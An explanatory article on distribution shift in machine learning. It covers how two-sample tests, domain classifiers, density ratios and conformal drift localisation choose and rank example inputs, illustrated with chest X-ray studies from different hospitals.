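# Choosing examples to illustrate a distribution shift, and what they show about where a model will fail

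## What a distribution shift is and why reviewers ask for examples

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a machine-learning model and the data it receives later. In statistical terms, each data set is a sample from a probability distribution, and accuracy measured on test data holds only for the distribution that data came from. Distributions change all the time, for example when a clinic buys a new scanner, a disease spreads, or night falls on the scene a camera records. A reviewer then has to decide whether to keep using the model, and will often ask for exemplars, which are real inputs picked from the data to show what the change looks like. It is fairly easy to rank thousands of inputs for this purpose, but harder to determine what a reviewer may conclude from the top-ranked ones.

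### A model that changed hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US government research hospital, and then ran it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In the usual terms, the NIH X-rays are the *source data*, the reference data used to train or test the model, and their distribution is p. The Mount Sinai X-rays are the *target data*, the new data that may have shifted, and their distribution is q.

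They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random film with pneumonia a higher score than a random film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.750 on NIH films that the network had not seen and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). At a third site, in Indiana, it was 0.725, a drop that could well be chance. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.644 to 0.807, was consistent with no drop or with a larger one than at Mount Sinai.

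The case is old but not unusual. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 AUC or more.

The films from the two hospitals differed in several ways. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and NIH's were 47. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues attribute that gap partly to the patients and partly to how the films were labelled. Their software counted a Mount Sinai film as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than NIH's.

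### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

To sort such differences, write x for the input (the film) and y for its label (pneumonia or not). In the broadest sense, which *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) adopts, a shift is any change in the joint distribution of x and y. That distribution factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

where p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x|y) the probability of an input given the label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

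Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes (p(x) ≠ q(x)) but the right answer for any given input stays the same (p(y|x) = q(y|x)). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In medical imaging, the common causes are differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

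*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is (p(y) ≠ q(y)), while the inputs for each answer keep the same distribution (p(x|y) = q(x|y)). For example, sick and healthy lungs each look the same as before, but more lungs are sick. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of an outbreak that occurs after a classifier's training data were collected. The share of each answer can differ widely between data sets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third data set, though the patients in the third set also differed in other ways.

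Label shift also changes what the model should conclude from an identical film. Suppose a shadow on the lung is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that shadow has about a 6% chance of pneumonia where the prevalence is 1.2%, and about a 72% chance where it is 34.2%. So p(y|x) changes with the prevalence. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless defines label shift with p(y|x) held constant. Under that definition, the prevalence could change only because the inputs did, and label shift would just be covariate shift. The paper's procedure resamples the source data until the prevalence matches and then compares the images again, which makes sense only under the usual definition.

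*Concept shift* means that the same input now has a different right answer, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). Mount Sinai's looser labelling rule is an example, since a doubtful film could count as negative at one hospital and positive at the other. In a pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, p(x) = q(x), so nobody could find the shift by looking at unlabelled films, however they are chosen.

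Mount Sinai probably had some of all three. Prevalence alone did not lower the AUC, because the AUC compares sick films with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. But prevalence greatly changed how often an alarm was right. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias, 1.5% of the films the network flagged at NIH were positive, against 40.1% at Mount Sinai, even though the network ranked patients less well at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues lacked the patient details to separate the causes any further.

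The distinction matters in practice because each kind of shift has its own remedy. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a light recalibration of the model's outputs can often deal with a change in prevalence. The same recalibration may badly damage the model's probabilities if the real cause is a new scanner.

### What a two-sample test answers

A hospital has new films long before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses, so monitoring usually begins with the inputs x alone. The standard tool is the *two-sample test*, which checks whether a batch of inputs from training and a batch from deployment could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a much-used comparison of such tests, writes the null hypothesis as p(x) = q(x) and the alternative as p(x) ≠ q(x).

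To run the test, the analyst first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as the class probabilities that the deployed model already produces. The analyst then computes a single number for the distance between the two batches. One popular measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity of pairs within the source batch to the average similarity of pairs within the target batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs with one member from each. Finally, the analyst pools the batches, splits them again at random and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. If very few of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports a shift.

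A test that detects no shift is weak evidence that nothing has changed. When Rabanser and colleagues altered a tenth of the target images in two standard collections (handwritten digits and small photographs), their best method detected the change in about a quarter of trials with 100 target images and about two thirds with 10,000. Detection also depends on which numbers are chosen in the first step. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners in a set of mammograms. With 250 target examinations, a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of these shifts, while tests on general image features (excluding those from a network with random weights) detected at least 80%.

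An alarm shows only that p and q differ, not how they differ, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot determine whether any particular input is in or out of distribution. A test on large samples from real institutions is also almost certain to find a difference. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compares three intensive-care data sets in pairs. Of 48 measurements that change during a patient's stay, between 18 and 29 differed significantly in every pair, on each of four summary statistics.

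Detecting a shift does not establish that it harms the model's performance. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of 100 objects by camera angle, using one half of the full rotation as the source data and the other half as the target. The test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built an even cleaner demonstration with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an X-ray into 1,024 internal numbers, from which a last layer computes the outputs. Some combinations of these numbers have no effect on the outputs, so the researchers could alter the numbers along those combinations and leave every output unchanged. A test on the internal numbers detected the change in all six such cases, and a test on the outputs detected it in none. The alterations were artificial, and both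 classifiers fell short of the study's required AUC of 0.75 (they scored 0.733 and 0.714), but two further networks that did clear 0.75 behaved the same way in a follow-up. Two distributions can differ in a direction that doesn't affect a given model's outputs, whether or not the model is a good classifier.

### From an alarm to a page of examples

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, observe that most earlier research stops at detecting a shift and assumes that a human operator will understand and handle it. For tabular data, they write, the usual next step is to compare averages, which can miss a great deal. If half of a hospital's X-rays get darker and half get lighter, the average brightness can stay the same. For images, the average of each pixel is hardly useful anyway.

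Individual inputs contain details that no summary was designed to capture. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency X-rays within Mount Sinai, and it made no mistakes. It could do this because the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored their images with light and dark reversed, so that air looked white. The researchers discovered this only when they went through images by hand. Kulinski and Inouye mention finding the samples that best illustrate the difference as one way to explain a shift. *LatentDiff* (2026), a method for comparing collections of millions of images, still relies on picking out the "maximally discriminative samples".

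A reviewer who asks for examples may want any of three things. She may want inputs that *show* the change because they plainly belong to the new data and not to the old. She may want inputs that *represent* the change, so that a few examples stand for most of what is new, as prototypes do for a whole data set. Or she may want inputs that the model *gets wrong*, since those are the ones that hurt patients.

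The emergency films show how much the answers can differ. Of the 31,076 portable films from Mount Sinai with a known department in Zech and colleagues' data, 2,235 (about 7%) came from the emergency department. If NIH kept no films with light and dark reversed, an emergency film would show the change at a glance, but a reviewer who saw nothing else would have a false picture of the other 93%. An ordinary bedside film of an elderly inpatient represents the hospital much better, but the reviewer might struggle to say what is new about it.

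The films that show how the data changed may not be the ones the pneumonia network gets wrong. It may classify reversed films correctly and miss a pneumonia on a film that could have come from NIH. One can look for inputs that show or represent a change using x alone, but finding errors also requires y, which here is the diagnoses. Even with the diagnoses, an error may have nothing to do with the move, since the network also made plenty of mistakes at NIH.

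### "Anomalous" and "typical"

The literature does not always keep these purposes separate, and its vocabulary adds to the confusion. Rabanser and colleagues train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs, and show the user the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target. They explain this under the heading "Obtaining Most Anomalous Samples", but in the same passage they offer these inputs as "an indication of what typical samples from the shifted distribution look like". In the abstract they refer to exemplars that "most typify the shift", and in the introduction to samples that appear "over-represented in the target data".

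In ordinary English, an anomalous thing is rare and unlike its neighbours, and a typical one is common and much like them. Read charitably, both words can fit the same input, because it can be anomalous by the standards of the source data and typical of the target data. That seems right if somebody has rotated every image in the target set. It is much less obviously right for Mount Sinai, where the films that look strangest beside NIH's may be a small minority. "Typical" is also ambiguous, since an input might be typical of the target data as a whole or only of the part that changed.

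Rabanser and colleagues also propose using the same list to judge whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it lowers accuracy on the target data. Someone would label the top-ranked inputs and check the model's answers on them, and poor results would be a reason to worry. A single ranking is therefore used to show the change, represent it and find the errors. The wording above the examples will affect how readers interpret them. If a page of reversed films is labelled "typical", a radiologist will expect many more at the hospital, but if it is labelled "anomalous", she may well dismiss them as isolated cases.

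## Scoring an input by how much more probable it is under the new data

Behind Rabanser and colleagues' list of exemplars lies one number for each input: the confidence with which a domain classifier assigns it to the target data. That confidence estimates the *density ratio*,

r(x) = q(x)/p(x),

which is how many times more probable an input is under the target data than under the source data. A ratio of 3 means that inputs like x turn up three times as often in a thousand target inputs as in a thousand source inputs. A ratio of 1 means that they are equally common in both, and a ratio of 0 that they have vanished. If the target data contain inputs like x and the source data never do, the ratio is infinite.

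A *shift score* is any number that rates how strongly an input belongs to the target data rather than the source data. The density ratio is the natural one to start with, because a domain classifier provides it with almost no extra work.

### Why a classifier's confidence estimates the ratio

Nobody can write down the density of chest X-rays, and estimating it from a few thousand films is hopeless because each film has so many pixels. A domain classifier avoids the problem by going straight to the ratio. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of source and target inputs and marks each with T = 0 for source or T = 1 for target. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x from the pool is a target input is

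P(T = 1 | x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The probability that it is a source input has the same denominator, with p(x) on top. Dividing one by the other leaves the odds, q(x)/p(x), and taking logarithms gives

log [P(T = 1 | x) / P(T = 0 | x)] = log [q(x)/p(x)].

So a classifier that outputs the correct probabilities also outputs the density ratio. If the analyst pools twice as many target inputs as source inputs, every input's odds double. That adds the same constant to every log-odds, so the ranking does not change.

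Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards these probabilities, as Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, explain. Training rewards the classifier with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If it outputs the probability D for "target" at x, its average reward there is proportional to

p(x) log(1 − D) + q(x) log D,

and this is largest when D = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that Bayes' rule gives. A trained network misses this ideal for three reasons, according to Cheng and Cloninger. It may be too simple to represent the true ratio, it sees only a finite sample, and its training may settle on a solution that is not the best available.

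The classifier's overall accuracy comes from the same function. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, prove that the correct probability is 1/2 at every input exactly when p = q. They also show that the best accuracy a domain classifier can reach on balanced data is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of inputs. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

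### The ranking procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests for GAN Evaluation and Causal Discovery*, set out to revive the use of such classifiers as two-sample tests, and suggested looking at the inputs that the classifier labels with the most and the least confidence. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar procedure. They split the source and target data into halves, train the domain classifier on one half of each, and count how often it is right on the other halves. If p = q, no classifier can do better than guess, so the number of correct answers follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. At the usual 5% level, the classifier has to get at least 61 of 100 held-out inputs right, or about 5,100 of 10,000, for the analyst to reject the hypothesis that it is guessing.

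They rank the inputs by confidence only if the classifier's accuracy differs significantly from chance. The user then sees both ends of the ranking: the inputs that look most like target data and those that look most like source data. They require the accuracy check first because even a classifier trained on two samples from the same distribution will rank some inputs at the top, and a reviewer who studied those inputs would be looking for meaning in noise.

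Rabanser and colleagues applied this procedure to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose official training and test images are supposed to be a random split. The domain classifier could distinguish the two sets, and many of the top-ranked images were sixes. When the researchers compared the average six from each set, they found that the training sixes lean slightly to the right and the test sixes are more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The top-ranked images pointed to the sixes, but only the averages showed how they differed, and the researchers remark that the difference does not look significant to the human eye.

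A domain classifier needs a lot of data. The one that Rabanser and colleagues tested detected 1% of their simulated shifts with 10 target images, 11% with 50 and 21% with 100. A test on the outputs of an ordinary digit or photo classifier detected 19%, 47% and 47% at the same sample sizes. The gap was smaller with 10,000 images, but the domain classifier still detected fewer shifts, 67% against 79%. This must be partly because the domain classifier has to learn the difference between source and target from scratch, using half the sample, whereas the ordinary classifier has already learned useful features from the source data. A hospital with 100 new films may therefore detect a shift from its ordinary classifier's outputs but get no examples of it from a domain classifier.

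Rabanser and colleagues also tried to find examples without a domain classifier, by looking for inputs whose removal would greatly raise the p-value of the overall test. If this had worked, an analyst could have used whichever test was most sensitive to choose examples. They describe the results as "unremarkable" and give no details. One likely difficulty is that removing any one input barely changes a statistic computed from hundreds.

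Some of the lost sensitivity comes from counting right and wrong answers, which treats a near-certain answer and a marginal one alike. Cheng and Cloninger instead compare the average log-odds of the held-out source inputs with that of the held-out target inputs. They judge the gap by random re-splitting, as in other two-sample tests, without retraining the network. In their experiments this did better than earlier network tests based on accuracy. (They call the log-odds a "witness function", a name that more often belongs to a smoothed difference between the densities, which can rank the same inputs in another order.)

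### Two normal distributions

A case with one number per input shows what the ranking does when the classifier is perfect. Let the source data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the target data N(1,1). One might think of a brightness reading that has gone up by one standard deviation at the new hospital. The constants in the two densities cancel, and the log ratio is

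log [q(x)/p(x)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 0.5.

The log ratio increases linearly with x, so the ranking orders the inputs from darkest to brightest. At x = 1, the most common value in the target data, the log ratio is 0.5 and the classifier gives "target" a probability of 0.62. At x = 4.4, the log ratio is 3.9 and the probability is 0.98.

The best rule for telling the two apart is to answer "target" whenever x is above 0.5. This is right 69% of the time, matching Lu and colleagues' formula for a total variation distance of 0.38. More data or computing power wouldn't improve on 69%, because the distributions overlap. Accuracy can therefore be modest even when the shift moved every reading, so modest accuracy doesn't by itself show that the classifier is poor.

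In this example, only about 4.5% of target inputs get a probability of 0.9 or more, and only about one in 3,000 lies beyond x = 4.4. In a batch of 10,000, the top three or so would lie beyond that point, well away from the ordinary target input at x = 1, so a reviewer who saw only those would overestimate the shift.

### Where the estimate is least reliable

A real classifier also has the least evidence about the inputs at the top of the ranking. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 inputs from each of the two normal distributions. About 23 target inputs will be above 3, compared with one or two source inputs, and about a quarter of such samples will have no source inputs above 3. The true ratio is finite, but the classifier has to extrapolate it from lower values of x.

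Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, ran almost this experiment. They trained small neural networks to estimate the ratio from 1,000 draws from each of two normal distributions, and moved the means apart step by step. The true ratio quickly became enormous, and the estimates were inaccurate where data were sparse. With the means 8 apart, the distributions barely overlapped, but the estimated ratio implied far less separation than there was.

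Xu and colleagues recommend dividing one density by the average of the two, which gives a relative ratio that lies between 0 and 2 and is easier to estimate. With the target density on top, this is 2q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), or twice the domain classifier's probability. The relative ratio always rises when the ordinary ratio does, so the exact versions of both rank inputs identically, but estimates of the relative ratio are steadier. They also cite evidence that ratios from ordinary classifiers can be badly biased when the samples differ in size or the distributions overlap poorly. In theory, unequal sample sizes only add a constant to the log-odds, but trained classifiers do not always match the theory.

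*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains what goes wrong when the samples separate completely. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means m and −m, the true log ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. But if every positive input came from one distribution and every negative input from the other, a logistic regression can always improve its training score by making the line steeper. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) gives the same warning about well-separated distributions. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, 2023) finds that the leading estimators of this kind still do badly in such cases. It proposes adding distributions that overlap both p and q, and training one classifier to tell all of them apart.

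How much this matters for choosing exemplars depends on the data. If each input is a single number, a slope that is too steep still leaves the inputs in the right order. But there are usually many ways to separate two samples of images perfectly, and each orders the target images differently, so the ranking depends on which one results from training.

That may be a feature no reviewer can see. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used two-sample tests to compare real photographs of bedrooms and faces with computer-generated ones. Tests on raw pixels separated the two almost perfectly, however good or bad the generated images looked, because all the generated images carried faint pixel-level artefacts. A page of top-ranked images would have been useless for explaining the difference. They then replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs, so that the comparison would depend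 on things like edges and textures. Scores for X-rays could also depend on invisible artefacts if two hospitals' machines compress their files differently.

### Rare inputs and shifted inputs

It is easy to confuse a shift score with an outlier score. An outlier score asks only whether x is rare under p, and an analyst can compute it without any target data. The density ratio asks whether x is more common under q than under p. The two often agree, since an input that the source data never contain is an outlier and also has an infinite ratio if it turns up in the target data. But they can disagree completely, as the two normal distributions show:

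| x | Source inputs at least this far from 0 | log [q(x)/p(x)] | Probability of "target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.006% | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 3.5 | 0.97 |

An outlier detector would flag −4 and 4 equally, but the domain classifier puts them at opposite ends of its ranking because an extremely dark film is even rarer at the new hospital than at the old one. If such a film arrived from the new hospital, it might well deserve a radiologist's attention, but it would be a bad illustration of the shift.

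A density ratio can be used to find outliers or to score a shift, depending on which samples the analyst compares. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) trains a binary classifier to distinguish the normal data from a "base" distribution, and uses the resulting density ratio to find outliers. The analyst has to obtain the base data separately. A domain classifier uses the target data as the second sample, so its density ratio is a shift score.

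Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two tasks when they discuss sample size. They note that with a single new input, the problem reduces to anomaly detection, because there is no target distribution to estimate. They also suggest that outlier detection might suit shifts that alter only a tenth of the target images, which their own tests often missed. It might help if the changed images look unusual compared with the source data, but not if they are ordinary images that have become more common.

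### When only the mix of classes changes

Label shift is the purest case of ordinary inputs becoming more common. Since the inputs within each class keep their distribution, q(x) is the sum over classes of q(y) p(x|y). Rewriting p(x|y) with Bayes' rule and dividing by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_y [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x).

The factor q(y)/p(y) is how much class y has grown. The density ratio is therefore an average of these growth factors, each weighted by the probability that x belongs to that class under the source data. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so inputs that almost certainly belong to the class that grew most get the highest scores.

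Suppose NIH and Mount Sinai differed only in the share of films with pneumonia, 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. Films with pneumonia would be 28.5 times as common at Mount Sinai, and films without it 0.67 times as common. A film that could only be pneumonia would score 28.5, and a perfect domain classifier would give it a 0.97 probability of coming from Mount Sinai. The film with a suspicious shadow from the earlier example, which had a 6% chance of pneumonia at NIH's prevalence, would score about 2.3, with a probability of 0.69.

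The highest-ranked films would be textbook pneumonias. They are ordinary films, and NIH has others just like them, but fewer. A heading such as "most anomalous samples" would badly mislead a radiologist, who might search each film for a peculiarity when what changed was how often such films appear. These are also the pneumonias a sound model is most likely to get right, so the top of the ranking is a poor place to look for its errors.

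When a class shrinks, the lowest-scoring inputs may be the useful examples. One of Rabanser and colleagues' simulated shifts, the "knock-out", removes some of the images of one class from the target data. Removing half of the zeros from a set of ten equally common digits lowers the zeros' share from 10% to 5.3%, a ratio of 0.53, and raises every other digit's share by a factor of 1.05. A perfect domain classifier would give every clear image of a digit other than zero the same probability of coming from the target data, 0.51, so the order among those images would be arbitrary. Only the bottom of the ranking, filled with zeros at a probability of 0.34, would show the change, which is a good reason to include examples from both ends.

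Such a shift is also hard to detect. In the half-knock-out example, the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.4% of the time. Across Rabanser and colleagues' knock-out experiments, which removed various fractions of a class, their best test detected the shift in 7% of trials with 100 target images and 70% with 10,000.

### Shifts too small to trigger the ranking

Because the ranking appears only after a significant test, the reviewer may never see a change that affects only a small group of inputs. Suppose that 2% of the target inputs are of an entirely new kind and the other 98% follow the old distribution. The total variation distance is 0.02, so the best possible accuracy is 51%. Even the best possible classifier would need roughly 9,600 held-out inputs for an even chance of a significant result. Yet its ranking would be ideal, since the new inputs all have an infinite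 ratio and would appear at the top. With a smaller batch, the test would usually miss significance, and the reviewer would not be shown those inputs.

In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) measured a related blind spot in detectors that monitor a model's error rate. They trained a small decision tree to predict approvals of artificial loan applications, then gradually changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen subgroup, such as applicants in a certain age and salary range. In an illustration where the subgroup made up 2% of the data, overall accuracy fell by only about 2%, while accuracy within the subgroup fell to zero.

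They compared four widely used detectors, running 100 experiments for each subgroup size, half with a change and half without. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, and none was satisfactory below that. The false alarm rate hardly depended on the subgroup's size, so the detectors failed on small subgroups by missing changes. They were also given the true answers, which a hospital with new films lacks. Because the change was a pure concept shift, a domain classifier given only the applications could not have detected it at any sample size.

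### Can a single input be "affected"?

*Drift localisation* is the task of deciding which inputs lie where the distribution has changed. In a factory, for instance, it would pick out the products that show a new kind of defect. It differs from drift detection, which determines when the distribution changed. A reviewer may want localisation as well as a ranking, because a ranking has a top even when nothing has changed, and it doesn't show where the changed inputs stop and the unchanged ones begin. Most of this literature is about data that arrive over time, so T here stands for the period an input comes from, before or after the change, instead of its source. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), describes drift as statistical dependence between the data X and the time T. If nothing has changed, an input gives no information about when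 it was collected.

Formally, the affected inputs form the set

L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)}.

With equal samples from before and after, P(T) is one half for each period, and L is the set of inputs where q(x) differs from p(x). *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) defines the same region as the smallest one outside which the two distributions are the same. This region is unique, apart from differences with probability zero, and it is empty only if there is no drift.

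Whether an input belongs to L depends on where it lies in the data, not on its individual history. In the two-normal example, the ratio at x = 1 is about 1.65, so for every 100 source inputs near that value, an equally large target sample has about 165. There is no way to tell which 65 are the extra ones, just as a statistician can count the excess deaths in a heatwave without knowing which of the dead would otherwise have lived. The ratio has to be infinite before one can say that the old distribution would not have produced a particular target input.

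### A conformal test for each input

Older methods for finding L mostly divide the data into small groups of similar inputs and test whether the proportions of "before" and "after" in each group differ from those overall. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, argue that this fails on images. Groups formed without looking at the dates seldom match the change. A method can use the dates of some inputs to form better groups, but it then has to test on the remaining inputs, which leaves few per group.

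Their alternative uses *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Here the classes are "before" and "after". If the method can confidently rule out one of them for an input, the input carries information about its date and so belongs to L.

1. Draw inputs at random from the pooled data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the pool. This leaves out about 37% of the inputs.
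2. Train a model on the drawn inputs to give each input a probability of "before" and of "after".
3. Take an input that was left out, and compare its "before" probability with those of the other left-out inputs that really are from before. The p-value for "before" is the share of them that score as low or lower, with the input itself counted in both the numerator and the denominator.
4. Compute the p-value for "after" in the same way, and keep the smaller of the two.
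5. Repeat with new random draws, and give each input the median of its p-values.

A small result means that the input looks less like one of the periods than nearly all the inputs that came from it. The held-out inputs calibrate only a single number, so the method needs far fewer of them than a test in every small group would. The model can also be of any type, because it doesn't have to sort the data into groups.

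Hinder and colleagues tested the method on three image collections where they knew which images had changed. For Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and NINCO (photographs of varied objects), they picked one class to appear throughout, one only before the change and one only after. Each run had 60 images from each period, and 10 of the 120 were drifting. The change in their new Fish-Head dataset is subtler. Nine kinds of object stay the same, but pictures of one fish, the tench, show its head turned to one side before the change and to the other side after it. They used 250 images per period for this dataset, with 98 of the 500 drifting, because no method did better than chance with fewer images.

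They ran each experiment 500 times and scored the methods by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random drifting image ranks above a random unchanged one. On Fashion-MNIST and NINCO, the conformal method scored higher than the other methods when it used a small neural network. On Fish-Head it scored highest with decision trees, and the neural-network version scored lower than an older tree-based method. With decision trees and several thousand random draws, the median AUC on Fish-Head levelled off at about 0.9, though the main comparison used only 100 draws.

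These are good results for such small samples, but the choice of model is a problem. Decision trees did best on Fish-Head and rather poorly on Fashion-MNIST, and an analyst with real data has no list of truly drifting images to use in choosing a model. Hinder and colleagues say that small samples, few drifting images and the choice of image features need further work.

The AUC also measures only how well the inputs are ordered, so it cannot show whether the p-values are calibrated. Step 4 counts inputs that look unusually unlike either "before" or "after". If nothing has changed, a single round will therefore flag about 10% of inputs at a nominal level of 5%. Taking the median over many rounds changes that rate by an amount that depends on the model.

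### When everything is affected, or nothing is

Even a perfect localiser can fail to help a reviewer choose which inputs to look at. When the distribution shifts from N(0,1) to N(1,1), the two densities are equal only at x = 0.5, so the localiser correctly marks every other input as "affected". Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer acknowledge this problem in their survey for cases such as a degrading sensor, which changes every reading it takes. The reviewer then needs an explanation of how the readings differ.

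One response is to count only differences above a certain size. The localisation procedure in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* flags an input only if the classifier's output differs from the overall proportions by more than a threshold set by the analyst. But where the change is gradual, the threshold determines how many inputs count as affected, and the data provide no basis for choosing it. In the two-normal example, about 72% of inputs count as affected if their probability of "target" must fall outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but about 5% do if the range is 0.1 to 0.9.

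Lu and colleagues account for this difficulty in their method. They compare road tests of self-driving cars, where a new version of the software may seem better only because it was tested in easier traffic. They first measure the overall shift with a domain classifier. If the shift is moderate, they average the classifier's probabilities over each scene's nearest neighbours and keep the neighbourhoods whose average differs clearly from one half. If it is large, they report it as global and don't localise it, since most neighbourhoods would differ anyway. In a trial on artificial data, they localised a shift for which the classifier's accuracy was 53.1% and treated one at 64.9% as too broad. By that standard the two normal distributions, at 69%, would also be too far apart.

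On real drives with the same software, accuracy was about 53% between weeks in one region and 66.5% between regions. Localising the weekly differences turned up more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the cars slow down, all of which a test engineer could check. But the regions of the data that the method found depended heavily on the scene encoding. The main encoding used 64 numbers per scene. With 10, the method found regions that hardly overlapped with the original ones, and with 128 it found none. The overall test detected the shift every time, with an accuracy of 54% to 56%. So an analyst can have solid evidence that two data sets differ without being able to say reliably which inputs the difference involves.

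The opposite problem arises when few or no inputs have changed. An analyst who tests 10,000 unaffected inputs, each at a true 5% level, should expect to flag about 500 of them. If another 100 inputs were affected and the test caught every one, five out of six flagged inputs would be false alarms. A strict correction for the number of tests would require a p-value below 0.000005. The conformal method can't produce one without about 200,000 left-out inputs from each period, because its smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of calibration inputs plus one. With 60 images per period, as in the Fashion-MNIST tests, that minimum is about 0.04. Milder corrections, which limit the proportion of false alarms among the flagged inputs, allow larger p-values, but these must still be well below 0.05 when only a few inputs have changed.

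Locating drift can be harder than detecting it, even when there are only a few categories to check. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulates data in five categories, with the drift concentrated in two of them. With 500 inputs in each sample, the test clearly rejects the hypothesis of no drift, but the method identifies exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. That rises to 83% with 1,000 inputs and 98% with 5,000.

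## Rare novelties and common changes: ranking by ratio or by difference

Ranking inputs by the density ratio q(x)/p(x) puts a new kind of input at the top, however rare it is. The obvious alternative is to rank by the difference q(x) − p(x), which is large only where the target data contain many more inputs than the source data did. The two rankings can disagree even in a very small example.

### One shift, two orders

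Suppose a hospital's chest X-rays come in three kinds: (A) upright films from the radiology department, (B) bedside films from portable machines, and (C) films with light and dark reversed. The shares below are invented.

| Kind of film | Source share p | Target share q | Ratio q/p | Difference q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: upright | 0.6000 | 0.4900 | 0.82 | −0.1100 |
| B: bedside | 0.3999 | 0.5000 | 1.25 | 0.1001 |
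| C: reversed | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 100 | 0.0099 |

C ranks first by ratio, 100 against 1.25, but B ranks first by difference, 0.1001 against 0.0099. In 10,000 films from each hospital, reversed films (C) go from 1 to 100, while bedside films (B) go from 3,999 to 5,000.

Both orders are right, but they have different uses. A radiologist who wants to know whether she will meet anything unfamiliar needs the ratio, which measures how strongly a given film suggests that it came from the new hospital. A reversed film is almost conclusive evidence of this, while a bedside film is very weak evidence. If she wants to know what mostly changed, she needs the difference, which measures how much of the change consists of films of a given kind. Bedside films make up 91% of the total growth and reversed films 9%.

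Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, separates the same two questions in particle physics, where researchers look for traces of an unknown process among many ordinary collisions. The first question is how much a collision contributes to the overall departure, and the second is whether it came from the unknown process. He shows that a density ratio gives the best ranking for the second question.

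The films illustrate his point if we treat the target data as the old mix of films plus a new component. Upright films fell to 82% of their former share, so the old mix can account for at most 82% of the target data. If it accounts for exactly that much, 99% of the reversed films belong to the new component, compared with 35% of the bedside films. Yet bedside films make up about 95% of the new component because there are so many of them.

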